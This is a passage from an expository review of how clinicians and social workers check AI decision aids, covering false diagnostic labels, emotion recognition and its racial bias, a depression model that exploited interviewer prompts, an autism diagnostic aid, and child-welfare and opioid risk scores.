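Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of treated patients who did and did not recover, and *c* and *d* are the same counts for untreated patients. The formula gives 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 for both groups in the first experiment and 0.70 − 0.70 = 0 for both in the second. The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which suggests that many doctors reported the recovery rate among treated patients without subtracting the rate among untreated patients.

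Yarritu and Matute tested whether expectations distort people's judgement of a treatment by changing how often they use it. They told 51 internet users either that eight of ten earlier patients had recovered with a drug or that eight of ten had recovered without it. Both statements were true of the task, in which 80% of patients recovered with or without the drug. Those who had heard about recoveries with the drug gave it to 74% of their patients and rated its effectiveness at 65. The others gave it to 45% and rated it at 45. In a second experiment, 114 people watched a fixed series of patients and could not choose whom to treat. The opening statement made no significant difference to their ratings, and only the share of treated patients affected them.

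Selective treatment is probably only part of the explanation. In *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025) gave 99 people, who were not recruited as doctors, the same effective drug to give to patients and the same false division of those patients. Participants with a large budget treated the two groups at similar rates, so they had a fair chance to compare them, but they still rated the drug as more effective for the "highly sensitive" patients. They seem to have relied on the label directly. Participants with a tight budget saved mainly by treating fewer "barely sensitive" patients, and their ratings of the drug differed more between the two groups. A shortage of treatment may therefore make a wrong label harder to discover as well as more damaging.

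### How much could the doctors have learned?

Vinas and colleagues write that the doctors had the information they needed to see that the labels were wrong. For the first experiment this is too harsh. A typical doctor left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, which is a very small sample for estimating recovery without the drug. The standard error of the difference between the drug's apparent effects in the two groups is

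$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{26.8}+\frac{0.2\times0.8}{3.2}+\frac{0.7\times0.3}{16.7}+\frac{0.2\times0.8}{13.3}}\approx0.29$$

The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 56 percentage points either way. Even a doctor who kept perfect records could not have ruled out a large difference between the groups. But the doctor could have noticed that treated patients recovered equally often under both labels, which should have raised some doubt. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the AI may have been a reasonable response to an unfamiliar disease, particularly as they had not told participants whether the system was validated or experimental.

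This defence is much weaker for the second experiment, because a doctor could ignore the labels and ask whether the drug worked at all. About 24 of 35 treated patients recovered, and about 18 of 25 untreated ones. The margin of error on the difference in recovery rates is about 23 percentage points, so these results are hard to reconcile with a drug that helps half or more of those who take it.

People also make this mistake without an AI label. Participants in the 2015 study *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information* rated a useless medicine at 54 out of 100 and an effective one at 70. The rating scale may explain part of the mistake. Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023) found that people report larger illusory effects on a scale that starts at zero than on one that also allows negative answers (*Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation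 phenomenon*). Vinas and colleagues used a scale that started at zero, which could have raised both groups' ratings but does not readily explain the 20-point gap between them.

### Outcomes under each label

A reviewer checking this kind of label needs the outcomes of both treated and untreated people under each label. A list of successes among treated patients is not enough, nor is the overall recovery rate in each group. One doctor will usually have too few patients for this check. Pooling the records of 100 doctors like those in the first experiment would reduce the margin of error from 56 points to about six.

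The treated and untreated patients must also be comparable. They were comparable in these experiments because a computer set the recovery rates without regard to anything the doctor knew. In a clinic, doctors choose whom to treat partly by how ill patients are, which can distort the comparison, just as extra care made asthma look protective in patients with pneumonia. Randomised trials avoid this problem, and can test a label by randomising patients to treatment or no treatment within each labelled group.

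Training can make people pay more attention to untreated cases. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* describes an earlier experiment by Barberia and colleagues in which trained participants were less likely to believe in a useless drug and still judged an effective one accurately. The trained participants gave the drug to fewer patients and so could see what happened without it, which seems to explain part of the benefit. A doctor cannot ethically withhold a drug that probably works just to learn more about it, so the untreated comparison usually has to come from trials or other clinics' records.

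The same gap in the evidence can affect the AI model. Benrimoh and colleagues report that their model tended to rank the antidepressant escitalopram first, and they suggest improving future versions with data from clinical use. If clinicians follow the ranking, those data will contain many patients on escitalopram and few comparable patients on other drugs, so retraining might not correct an initial error in the ranking. Randomly assigning consenting patients to one of two drugs that the model ranks almost equally would supply some of the missing comparisons.

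## Studies of inferring emotion and mental disorder from behaviour

In the experiments with false labels, doctors could at least see whether each patient recovered. Someone checking an AI system's reading of a person's emotions usually has no such outcome to compare it with. A biopsy can show whether a lump that a heatmap highlights is cancer, but no laboratory test can show whether a man felt angry when he lowered his eyebrows, or confirm that he is depressed.

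### Whose judgement the label records

Developers therefore train these systems on people's judgements. For a photograph, the label is usually the emotion an annotator picks from a list after looking at the face. For depression, it may be a questionnaire score or a clinician's earlier diagnosis. These labels are all proxies, because an observer cannot see what a person feels, a questionnaire works only if people notice their feelings and can put them into words, and a past diagnosis depends on who reached a clinician and what that clinician thought.

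Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, found no objective measure, alone or combined with others, that reliably distinguishes one emotion from the rest. During anger, for example, skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same. Brain imaging studies have found patterns for particular emotions, but the patterns differ from study to study.

This can make the checking circular. Suppose annotators choose "angry" whenever they see lowered eyebrows. The model learns the same association, the explanation correctly identifies the eyebrows as the basis for the output, and a psychologist who also associates lowered eyebrows with anger finds the explanation convincing. The label, the output and the psychologist's approval all rest on the same belief about eyebrows, and nobody has checked it by asking the person how they felt.

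### How reliably a face shows an emotion

Barrett and colleagues tested whether facial expressions reveal anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. For a scowl to reveal anger, people must scowl most of the time when they are angry (reliability) and rarely scowl otherwise (specificity).

The largest statistical summary in Barrett and colleagues' review covers 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The correlation between the expected expression and a measure of the emotion averaged 0.31, so one accounts for about 10% of the variation in the other. On average, people made the expected expression in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Barrett and colleagues count 20% to 40% as weak evidence of reliability and 70% or more as strong evidence.

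Specificity is largely unknown, because most studies do not report how often people make an expression without feeling the emotion. This gap matters to anyone reading an explanation. Suppose a patient is angry in 10% of video clips and scowls in 22% of those. If he also scowls in 1% of the other clips, 71% of his scowls come from anger. If he scowls in 5% of the others, perhaps because he is concentrating, only 33% of his scowls come from anger, but the software would still give "lowered eyebrows" as its reason.

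Smiles are also an unreliable sign of emotion. Psychologists long treated the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth, as a sign of real happiness. In one study that Barrett and colleagues describe, only eight of 55 judo fighters smiled this way after winning a match, and all eight did so while interacting with other people.

People also interpret facial expressions differently across cultures. Western researchers associate a wide-eyed, gasping face with fear, but people in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea tend to read it as a threat. A later study, *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, found little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of Tanzania. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* found that even actors' faces matched the emotion they were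 portraying with moderate reliability and specificity for only three of 13 categories.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not justify inferring a person's emotional state from facial expressions. *Faking It Isn't Making It*, a review from July 2025, still describes the link between felt emotion and facial expression as weak and variable, although stronger than chance.

Researchers who defend inferring emotion from expressions mostly object to how it is tested. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Jessica Tracy and other emotion researchers write in a commentary published with the 2019 review that most scientists find facial expressions meaningful even if they don't match six emotions one to one. They propose measuring the voice, head and body along with the face, to capture responses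 such as an embarrassed smile.

Later work supports part of this reply. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) analysed 45,231 videos of people reacting in North America, Europe and Japan, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024) found that 21 of 28 dimensions of expression had very similar meanings across cultures. However, the second result is about how observers interpret expressions, and observers in several countries may agree that a person looks angry when that person is not.

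The number of dimensions is also in dispute. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (2025) examines earlier work in which some of the same defenders started from 34 emotions, collected 2,185 videos meant to evoke them and asked viewers which of the 34 they felt. Critics think the statistical method favours the categories the researchers started with.

Both sides accept that faces carry some information, but they disagree about how much a richer recording could recover. A clinician needs to know how often a given reading is wrong for patients like the one being assessed, and neither the review nor the replies report that figure.

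### Anger and contempt in Black faces

For years, companies have sold software that reads emotions from faces, although some laws now restrict its use. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Rhue compared how two commercial services scored emotions in photographs of Black and White basketball players. These were official photographs of 400 professional players, according to Privacy International's *Emotion-reading facial recognition displays racial bias*.

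In *Emotion-reading tech fails the racial bias test*, published in The Conversation, Rhue reports that, on average, Face++ rated Black faces twice as angry as White faces, and Microsoft's Face API rated them three times as contemptuous. Face++ detected that two players, Collison and Hayward, were smiling, but scored Collison as nearly as angry as he was happy.

Rhue then compared players who smiled to the same degree. The difference in anger remained for Face++. For Microsoft, the difference in contempt appeared when expressions were ambiguous and disappeared as the smiles widened. Nobody knows what the players felt, but for the anger scores to be fair, Black players would have had to be angrier than White players with the same smile, which is implausible in official team photographs.

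Those results describe the services of 2018. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, tested two research models on photographs of people whom observers had assigned to one of seven racial groups. They sampled 2,650 predictions and inspected the faces by eye. Among faces the models had labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted, the share actually smiling was 23.4% for White people, 29.8% for Latino, 33% for Black, 35.2% for Indian, 35.6% for East Asian and 37.7% for Southeast Asian people.

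Khan and Stinson conclude that the models were more likely to assign a negative emotion to smiling people who were not White. Their figures do not quite establish this, because the share of negative labels that go to smiling faces also depends on how many people in each group smile. Suppose a model gives negative labels to 5% of smiling faces and 50% of unsmiling ones, whatever the person's race. In a group of 1,000 people of whom 600 smile, 30 of the 230 negative labels (13%) go to smiling faces. If 800 smile, 40 of the 140 do (29%). The direct measure would be the proportion of smiling people in each group who receive a negative label.

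Khan and Stinson also examined the photographs that developers use to train such models. About 41% of a sample from two leading datasets showed posed expressions, although the datasets are supposed to contain natural ones. The true share may be higher, because they counted a smile with raised cheeks as genuine unless something else suggested posing, and people can smile that way deliberately.

Software that infers emotion from text has a similar problem, and the evidence for it is stronger. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) selected 875 tweets from Los Angeles written between 2010 and 2014. Half had many features of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Three African American speakers of the dialect supplied the reference labels for that half, and a mix of speakers and non-speakers labelled the other half.

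Among tweets that the annotators considered free of anger, a popular model called SpanEmo detected anger in 25% of those in General American and 60% of those in the dialect. Models based on GPT also falsely detected anger more than twice as often in the dialect tweets. The study used GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI has since superseded, so newer models may do better or worse.

The three dialect speakers generally marked more emotion than the outsiders did, except for disgust in the dialect tweets. This should have reduced the number of false alarms for anger, so the false alarms probably didn't arise because these speakers recognised less anger than other annotators would have. Three people cannot represent a whole community, and Dorn and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the labels "silver" instead of gold.

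The most useful finding for expert checking is that profanity influenced both the models and the outside annotators more than it influenced the dialect speakers, who could presumably tell when it was affectionate or just emphatic. An attribution that listed a swear word as the reason for the label "angry" would therefore be faithful to the model. A reviewer from outside the community would probably find it plausible, but someone who speaks the dialect is much more likely to object.

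### A depression model that listened to the interviewer

Many depression classifiers are trained on DAIC-WOZ, a collection of 189 interviews in American English. An animated character called Ellie asks the questions, controlled by a person in another room who chooses from 191 prompts. Each participant has a score on the PHQ-8 questionnaire.

Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained two kinds of language model on these interviews. One version of each read only the participant's words, and another read only Ellie's. They compared the versions by their F1 score,

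$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where *P* is the share of people flagged as depressed who are depressed, and *R* is the share of depressed people whom the model flags. They calculated the same score for the people without depression and averaged the two. The versions that never saw a word from the participant did better, scoring 0.84 against 0.72 for one kind of model and 0.88 against 0.85 for the other.

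An explanation showed where the information came from. The second kind of model gives every word a probability of indicating depression. Burdisso and colleagues marked the words that favoured depression and plotted their position in each interview. These words were scattered throughout the conversation in the version trained on participants' responses, but in the version trained on Ellie's prompts they clustered after the halfway point, where she asks about past mental health problems. A model trained on only the second half of Ellie's prompts scored 0.84, the same as with all her prompts, while one trained on the first half scored 0.60.

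In one interview, the model relied on just four of Ellie's questions and did not use her question about whether the participant had ever been diagnosed with depression. Ellie asks many people that question, but she asks follow-up questions, such as whether the person still goes to therapy, only after a "yes". The model had learned to use her questions as a sign that the operator had heard a "yes". This shortcut would fail for people with undiagnosed depression, whom screening is meant to find.

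The plot exposed the fault because it showed who was speaking and when. A ranked list of influential words could easily have hidden it. The interviewer's questions that revealed which group a participant belonged to included the words "therapy", "cope" and "useful", and a psychiatrist who saw these in a report would probably assume that the patient had said them. A written summary such as "talks about therapy and coping" would be even more misleading, because it would attribute the interviewer's words to the patient.

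Testing a model that reads only Ellie's words shows that the shortcut is available, but it doesn't show how much other researchers' published models, which read both speakers, used it. One could measure this by deleting Ellie's follow-up questions from such a model's input and counting how many predictions change.

In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on more data, including ANDROIDS, a set of interviews with 116 Italian speakers. They also reported results on separate test interviews. Scores on development interviews, which researchers use to choose a model's settings, tend to be too high.

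| Interviews | Model | Participant's words, development | Interviewer's words, development | Participant's words, test | Interviewer's words, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | Keyword model | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| ANDROIDS | Keyword model | 0.93 | 0.97 | none | none |
| ANDROIDS | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 | none | none |

(Longformer is a language model for long documents. The ANDROIDS scores are averages over five divisions of the data.)

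On the DAIC-WOZ test interviews, the keyword model's score fell by about 0.25 whichever speaker's words it read, so the high scores of 2024 were partly a result of tuning. Longformer, which had done better with the interviewer's words, now did better with the participant's. On E-DAIC, an extension of the collection with a fully automatic interviewer, Longformer scored 0.56 on test interviews with the interviewer's words and 0.40 with the participant's. Models can use the interviewer's words as a shortcut, but how well this works on new people depends on the model and the interviews.

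The Italian result is the strangest, because the interviewers were told to say very little. The keyword model focused on prompts about family, the past week and work. Watawana and colleagues attribute the result to the structure of the interviews. Transcription could also have contributed, since software produced the text for both ANDROIDS and E-DAIC. One printed excerpt from E-DAIC has the interviewer saying "Thanks for watching!", which is almost certainly an error. If the software makes such errors more often in long silences, a model could be using them to detect the silences.

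### One sign, several origins

In the interviews, the behaviour that influenced the model came from someone other than the patient. More often, the behaviour is the patient's own but has a different cause from the one the reader assumes. The 67-year-old man with a still face is one example, and the table gives others.

| Behaviour in the explanation | Likely reading | Another possible origin | What could help to tell them apart |
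|---|---|---|---|
| Still face, slow movement | Depression | Parkinson's disease, or a drug that causes similar stiffness | A neurological examination, the medication list and the date the change began |
| Little eye contact, few changes of expression | Low mood or lack of interest | Autism | Whether the person has been like this since childhood |
| Lowered eyebrows, tightened eyes | Anger | Pain | Asking about pain, and looking again after pain relief |
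| A child does not respond to their name | Autism | Deafness | A hearing test |
| Long pauses, short answers | Depression | Speaking a second language | An interview in the person's first language |

In every row, the explanation could describe both the model and the behaviour correctly. But if nobody recorded the patient's hearing, first language or prescriptions, the explanation cannot include them as reasons, and a reader can easily miss the omission because the list of reasons looks complete.

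Medication can make the error worse over time. Doctors sometimes add an antipsychotic to an antidepressant, and some antipsychotics can stiffen the face and slow movement. Software that monitors the patient might report these side effects as worsening depression. A doctor who responded by raising the antipsychotic dose would make the side effects worse.

Finding another cause for a sign does not rule out the first diagnosis. Many people with Parkinson's disease are also depressed, and a deaf child may also be autistic. The clinician has to look for evidence that does not depend on the ambiguous sign, such as what the patient enjoys or how the child communicates by gesture.

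Developers can reduce the risk by stating for whom a tool is unreliable. In *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device*, Sohl, Linstead and colleagues list the exclusions for Canvas Dx, an aid to diagnosing autism. These include known deafness or blindness, physical impairments that affect the use of the hands, epilepsy and certain genetic conditions. Such a list helps only if someone has already identified the condition, so a child with undetected hearing loss would still qualify.

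### An autism aid that can decline to answer

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised Canvas Dx for use alongside clinical judgement in children aged 18 to 72 months with signs of developmental delay. A caregiver answers a questionnaire and uploads two home videos, trained analysts answer questions about the videos, and a clinician answers a third set of questions after observing the child. An algorithm combines the answers, without interpreting the child's face, and returns "positive", "negative" or "indeterminate".

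In *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism*, Megerian, Dey and colleagues (2022) compared the device's output with specialists' diagnoses for 425 children in six US states. Several of the researchers worked for the manufacturer, Cognoa.

| Device output | Autism | Another developmental or behavioural condition | No condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
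| Positive | 63 | 15 | 0 | 78 |
| Indeterminate | 58 | 206 | 26 | 290 |
| Negative | 1 | 42 | 14 | 57 |

The device gave no answer for 68% of the children. When it did answer, 80.8% of its positive results and 98.3% of its negative results matched the specialists' diagnosis. The reported sensitivity of 98.4% excludes the 58 autistic children who received no answer. The device identified 63 of all 122 autistic children, or about half.

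Megerian and colleagues write that without the indeterminate option, sensitivity would fall to 51.6% (63 of 122) and specificity to 18.5% (56 of 303). Those figures count every indeterminate result as a mistake. Without the option, the device would have classified some of the 290 children with indeterminate results correctly, so the figures exaggerate the option's benefit. The option still seems sensible, because 91% of these children had at least one developmental or behavioural condition, and many such conditions resemble autism.

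The reference diagnoses were uncertain too. In 79% of cases, the specialist who reviewed the case agreed with the one who had examined the child, and another specialist decided the rest. For a third of the 15 false positives, one specialist had diagnosed autism. All 15 children had some other condition that might benefit from similar early help, so these errors were probably less harmful than a false positive for a child with no difficulties.

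Megerian and colleagues detected no difference in the device's performance between girls and boys because the confidence intervals overlapped, but intervals can overlap slightly even when a difference is statistically significant. Positive results were correct for 12 of 20 girls and 51 of 58 boys, a gap that chance alone would produce only about 2% of the time. The trial compared many subgroups, so one such gap is weak evidence of a fault in the device. Specificity was fairly similar for girls (75%) and boys (82%), and a smaller proportion of the girls who received an answer were autistic, which probably explains most of the gap. Clinicians should still know that eight of the 20 positive results for girls were wrong.

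Some clinicians may also misread "indeterminate" as reassuring, as clinicians perhaps did with the hidden scores in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. In this study, clinicians who did so would overlook autism in 58 children, a fifth of those with an indeterminate result.

According to Sohl and colleagues, the clinician sees the result, the caregiver's answers, the clinician's own answers and the videos. The product also generates a report that relates the child's difficulties to the diagnostic criteria for autism. Sohl and colleagues do not list the video analysts' answers, or any measure of how much each answer counted, among the things a clinician can see. A clinician can therefore watch the videos to check whether the child behaves as the caregiver described, but cannot tell which answers led to the result. For a single diagnosis, checking the child's behaviour is probably more useful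 than checking how the model reached its result, given how rarely attributions have helped clinicians to notice errors.

Sohl and colleagues tested the device in ordinary primary care between April 2022 and November 2023, with 80 children and seven clinicians trained specially in autism. Cognoa sponsored the study. Children received a diagnosis an average of 39 days after enrolment, while the typical wait for a first appointment at nearby specialist centres was 180 to 264 days. The clinicians reported that some children still needed a further structured observation.

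The device gave an answer for 52.5% of these children, and every answer matched the final diagnosis. However, the clinicians saw the device's output before making that diagnosis, so the agreement may partly reflect their willingness to follow it. The earlier trial's figure of 80.8% is a better guide to how far a clinician can rely on a positive result, because the specialists in that trial did not see the output.

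## Field studies of risk scores about people's behaviour

The clinicians who tested the autism aid had special training and few cases. Most professionals who receive a score about someone's behaviour have far more cases, a manager who may question their decisions, and information that the software was not given. Researchers can study how these conditions affect checking by watching professionals at work or analysing the records they leave.

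### A score for each report of neglect

Since August 2016, the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used an algorithm called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. When a teacher or relative reports a concern, a call screener recommends whether to investigate the family, and a supervisor decides. State law requires an investigation of every report of abuse, so the tool can affect decisions only about other reports, most of which allege neglect.

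The tool predicts whether a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. Its inputs include earlier reports, contact with courts and jails, and birth records (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). The model does not use race. It covers parents and alleged perpetrators as well as children, and converts each child's predicted risk to a score from 1 to 20. The screener sees only the highest score in the household.

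A child's removal from home is only a proxy label for danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied agreement among child welfare hotline workers and found cases that the workers treated as high-risk but that models trained to predict removal did not classify as high-risk.

*Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) describes three displays that screeners may see, none of which gives a reason. If the score is 18 or more and a child in the household is under 16, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software selects an investigation by default. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the screen shows "low-risk protocol" and the default is no investigation. In all other cases, the screener sees the number. Supervisors can override either default.

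The county was still using the tool at that time and planned to add training on how it works, feedback to screeners about their overrides, and possibly separate scores for different outcomes. In their July 2026 article, Rittenhouse and colleagues also describe the tool as in use.

### When the scores were wrong

For part of the tool's first 17 months, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of a family's records, so the tool calculated the family's score from an incomplete history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores with the correct data and compared them with those screeners had seen. Most of the errors were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the label "mandatory screen-in", which at that time marked the highest scores.

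Screeners took the tool into account but did not always follow it. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among families whose correct score was in the mandatory range. They investigated only 66% of the reports that carried the mandatory label.

The screeners' decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60% of those whose score was too low for investigation, and around 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low and 15% of the others. Investigators do not see the score, so their decisions give some independent support to the screeners' decisions.

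The screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the reports wrongly labelled mandatory. For lower scores, they treated overestimated cases much like correctly scored ones. A software fault could therefore still lead to a family being investigated.

The records do not show whether any screener realised that a score was wrong. A screener who read the family's file, listened to the caller and gave the score little weight would have produced the same pattern without noticing an error. Screeners still did better than clinicians given faulty advice in most of the vignette experiments. This may be because the screeners could see the correct records in another system, knew details of the allegation that the model lacked, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

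That last advantage may be temporary. Another team interviewed nine call screeners for a 2022 study, and four of them had never done the job without the tool. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior screeners chose to investigate more often than junior ones for reports with the same score and features. A change in staff could therefore change the results even if the software stayed the same.

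De-Arteaga and colleagues considered whether an explanation would have helped. If the screen had listed the values behind each score, a worker might have noticed a zero where the file showed five earlier reports. But workers might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the file, which would have made the low scores harder to catch. The data don't show whether explanations would have helped, because nobody saw one.

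### Guessing at the reasons

The screen didn't show workers the reasons for the model's scores, so they tried to infer them. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. The county publishes documents about the model but deliberately told its workers little, because the designers feared that workers would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted.

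Screeners guessed scores before running the tool and discussed surprising ones with colleagues. Some ran it twice, once with a relative included and once without, to see how much that person's records changed the score. This is a simple version of the perturbation tests that engineers use, but it changes many inputs at once. Adding a father adds his criminal record and any earlier reports about his other children, so the screener cannot tell which of these raised the score.

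Many of their guesses were right. Earlier reports do raise the score, as does a very young alleged victim. Other guesses were wrong:

- Workers thought that a report with more people in it got a higher score. This is true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but a larger number of children lowers the score.
- Some thought that receiving public assistance raised the score, although the model had stopped using welfare records in November 2018.
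- One screener said that the current allegations had no effect, then added two and watched the score rise.

One supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. Several workers had come to see the tool as unreliable.

The workers used these guesses to decide whether a score deserved attention. In one case, a screener attributed a high score to the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, and the team overrode the score. In other cases, screeners believed that separated parents had created a long history by reporting each other out of spite, and that the child was not in danger. Screeners are right to consider what a recorded feature means in a particular family, but this check depends on identifying the feature that raised the score. A screener who wrongly attributes a score of 19 to a custody dispute may dismiss a warning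 that came from something else.

Workers also had reasons other than trust to agree with the tool. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory label, and some workers said they sometimes approved investigations against their own judgement. Overrides required a written justification, which they found tedious. Some had stopped sending feedback because the replies mostly explained why the score was right. One supervisor, however, went against a score of 13 and decided not to investigate the family, partly to spare overworked caseworkers.

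These pressures would not have shown up in an experiment with invented cases, because participants have no caseload and no manager who counts their overrides. They would not show up in the county's decision records either, which look the same whether a worker agreed willingly or reluctantly. But Kawakami and colleagues observed only 21 screening decisions made with the tool, all in one office, and people may behave differently when a researcher is sitting beside them.

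The Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges the workers' confusion and the pressure they reported, but concludes from the research as a whole that staff have used the tool prudently. Both accounts can be true, since screeners resisted many wrong scores in 2016 and 2017 and some later screeners felt less free to do so.

### Racial disparities with and without discretion

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. After the county sent corrected data, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis. The table gives the share of children whose families were, or would have been, investigated.

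| | Black children | White children | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The last row assumes that workers investigated every child the researchers classed as high-risk. That is 58% of all children, far more than workers actually investigated, and the number of investigations can affect the size of the gap. But a stricter rule would still leave a gap of 11.7 percentage points, since the mandatory label alone would have covered 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of White children.

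Interviews suggested that workers narrowed the gap by discounting old records they considered irrelevant. Such records are more common in some communities than in others. In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), one worker said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) calls it ironic that a tool meant to improve decisions left call screeners to correct its biases.

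The corrected data reversed another result. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate at predicting removals than workers using it. In the new analysis, the tool alone was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate, and they doubt that the comparison is fair, because workers are trying to judge a child's immediate safety, not the chance of removal within two years.

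Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the tool-only comparison is "purely theoretical", because the county never intended to rely on the tool alone. They compared 79,725 reports from before and after the county introduced the tool. Workers were initially 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it was about a Black child, and this gap shrank by 3.3 points after the tool's introduction. The gap in removals within three months shrank by about 1.7 points, or 48%. The county's 2024 review gives a reduction of 73%, which comes from an earlier draft of their paper that counted removals only among investigated families.

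These findings are compatible. A tool can have a larger racial gap than its users and still reduce theirs, if it makes them more consistent and they correct its worst errors. The main disagreement is over how much of the reduction the tool caused. Two of the three researchers on the Rittenhouse study helped to develop the tool. Their comparison over time also relies on nothing else having changed the gap in those years, although they found no sign of different trends beforehand.

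Their effect was also concentrated among high-risk reports, where the software selects an investigation by default and hides the numerical score. The default could therefore have narrowed the gap even if screeners learned nothing from the prediction. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that investigations in the mandatory range rose for both races, slightly more for White children. Some of the narrowing probably came from investigating more White families, and whether that helped them depends on what the investigators found and did.

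### A trial of scores without reasons

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) avoided the problem of changes over time by randomising families. In a Colorado county, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they could see a score from 1 to 20 for some families but not for others. The trial covered 4,681 children.

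The workers knew what kinds of records the model used, but the screen did not show why a particular score was high or low. It did show the predicted chance of removal, which was 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20, but the teams seem to have discussed only the score. Someone who hears "20 out of 20" may not realise that more than half of such children are predicted to stay at home.

Children whose families had a visible score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six outcomes in advance but not the index, so the evidence for a benefit is encouraging but not strong. Only about 170 of the children were Black, which is too few for firm conclusions about race.

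The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of those with high scores. Judging by their notes, they seem to have spent more time discussing recent changes in a family, perhaps because the score had already summarised its past. The model did not use the current allegation, so the workers and the model contributed different information. This probably suits checking better than having a person and a model examine the same X-ray.

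Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in between. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and ignored the context, and they seldom changed their decision. These objections may be correct, but they could be raised against any score, so raising them is not a check of the particular score.

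The Colorado trial shows that a score can help without an explanation, but it does not show whether an explanation would have helped more. To find out, an agency would have to assign some families to a score alone and others to a score with an explanation. Observational studies rarely provide that comparison, because agencies usually introduce explanations along with a new model, new training and new rules, and because the workers who open an explanation tend to be those who already have doubts about the case.

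Explanations could also mislead screeners. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed explanations for child welfare screeners in Colorado. *Sibyl* (2021) reports that teams there discussed each case for only one to two minutes. According to MIT News, the explanations compared each child with the average in a database of abuse and neglect cases, so three earlier reports could appear to lower a child's risk if the average child had more. A screener could easily mistake this for a fault and distrust a model that was working correctly.

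### Opioid scores and the patient with several doctors

NarxCare, a product of the US company Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss Health), displays reasons for its scores. It summarises US states' records of a patient's prescriptions for controlled drugs, and shows prescribers and pharmacists separate scores from 000 to 999 for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants. The scores rise with the number of prescribers and pharmacies, the amount of the drug and the overlap between prescriptions. Another score estimates the patient's risk of overdose. The screen also shows a timeline of prescriptions and warnings about features such as a large number of prescribers.

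A woman with cancer in her bones might get morphine from her oncologist, a short course of another opioid from her surgeon and a higher dose from a palliative care doctor. If her usual pharmacy runs out and she fills one prescription elsewhere, she has three prescribers, two pharmacies, a high dose and overlapping prescriptions. Someone who visits several doctors to obtain opioids for misuse can have the same record. Every reason on the screen would be accurate for both people. The prescriptions do not show why either of them needed the drug, but a phone call to the oncologist would explain the woman's need.

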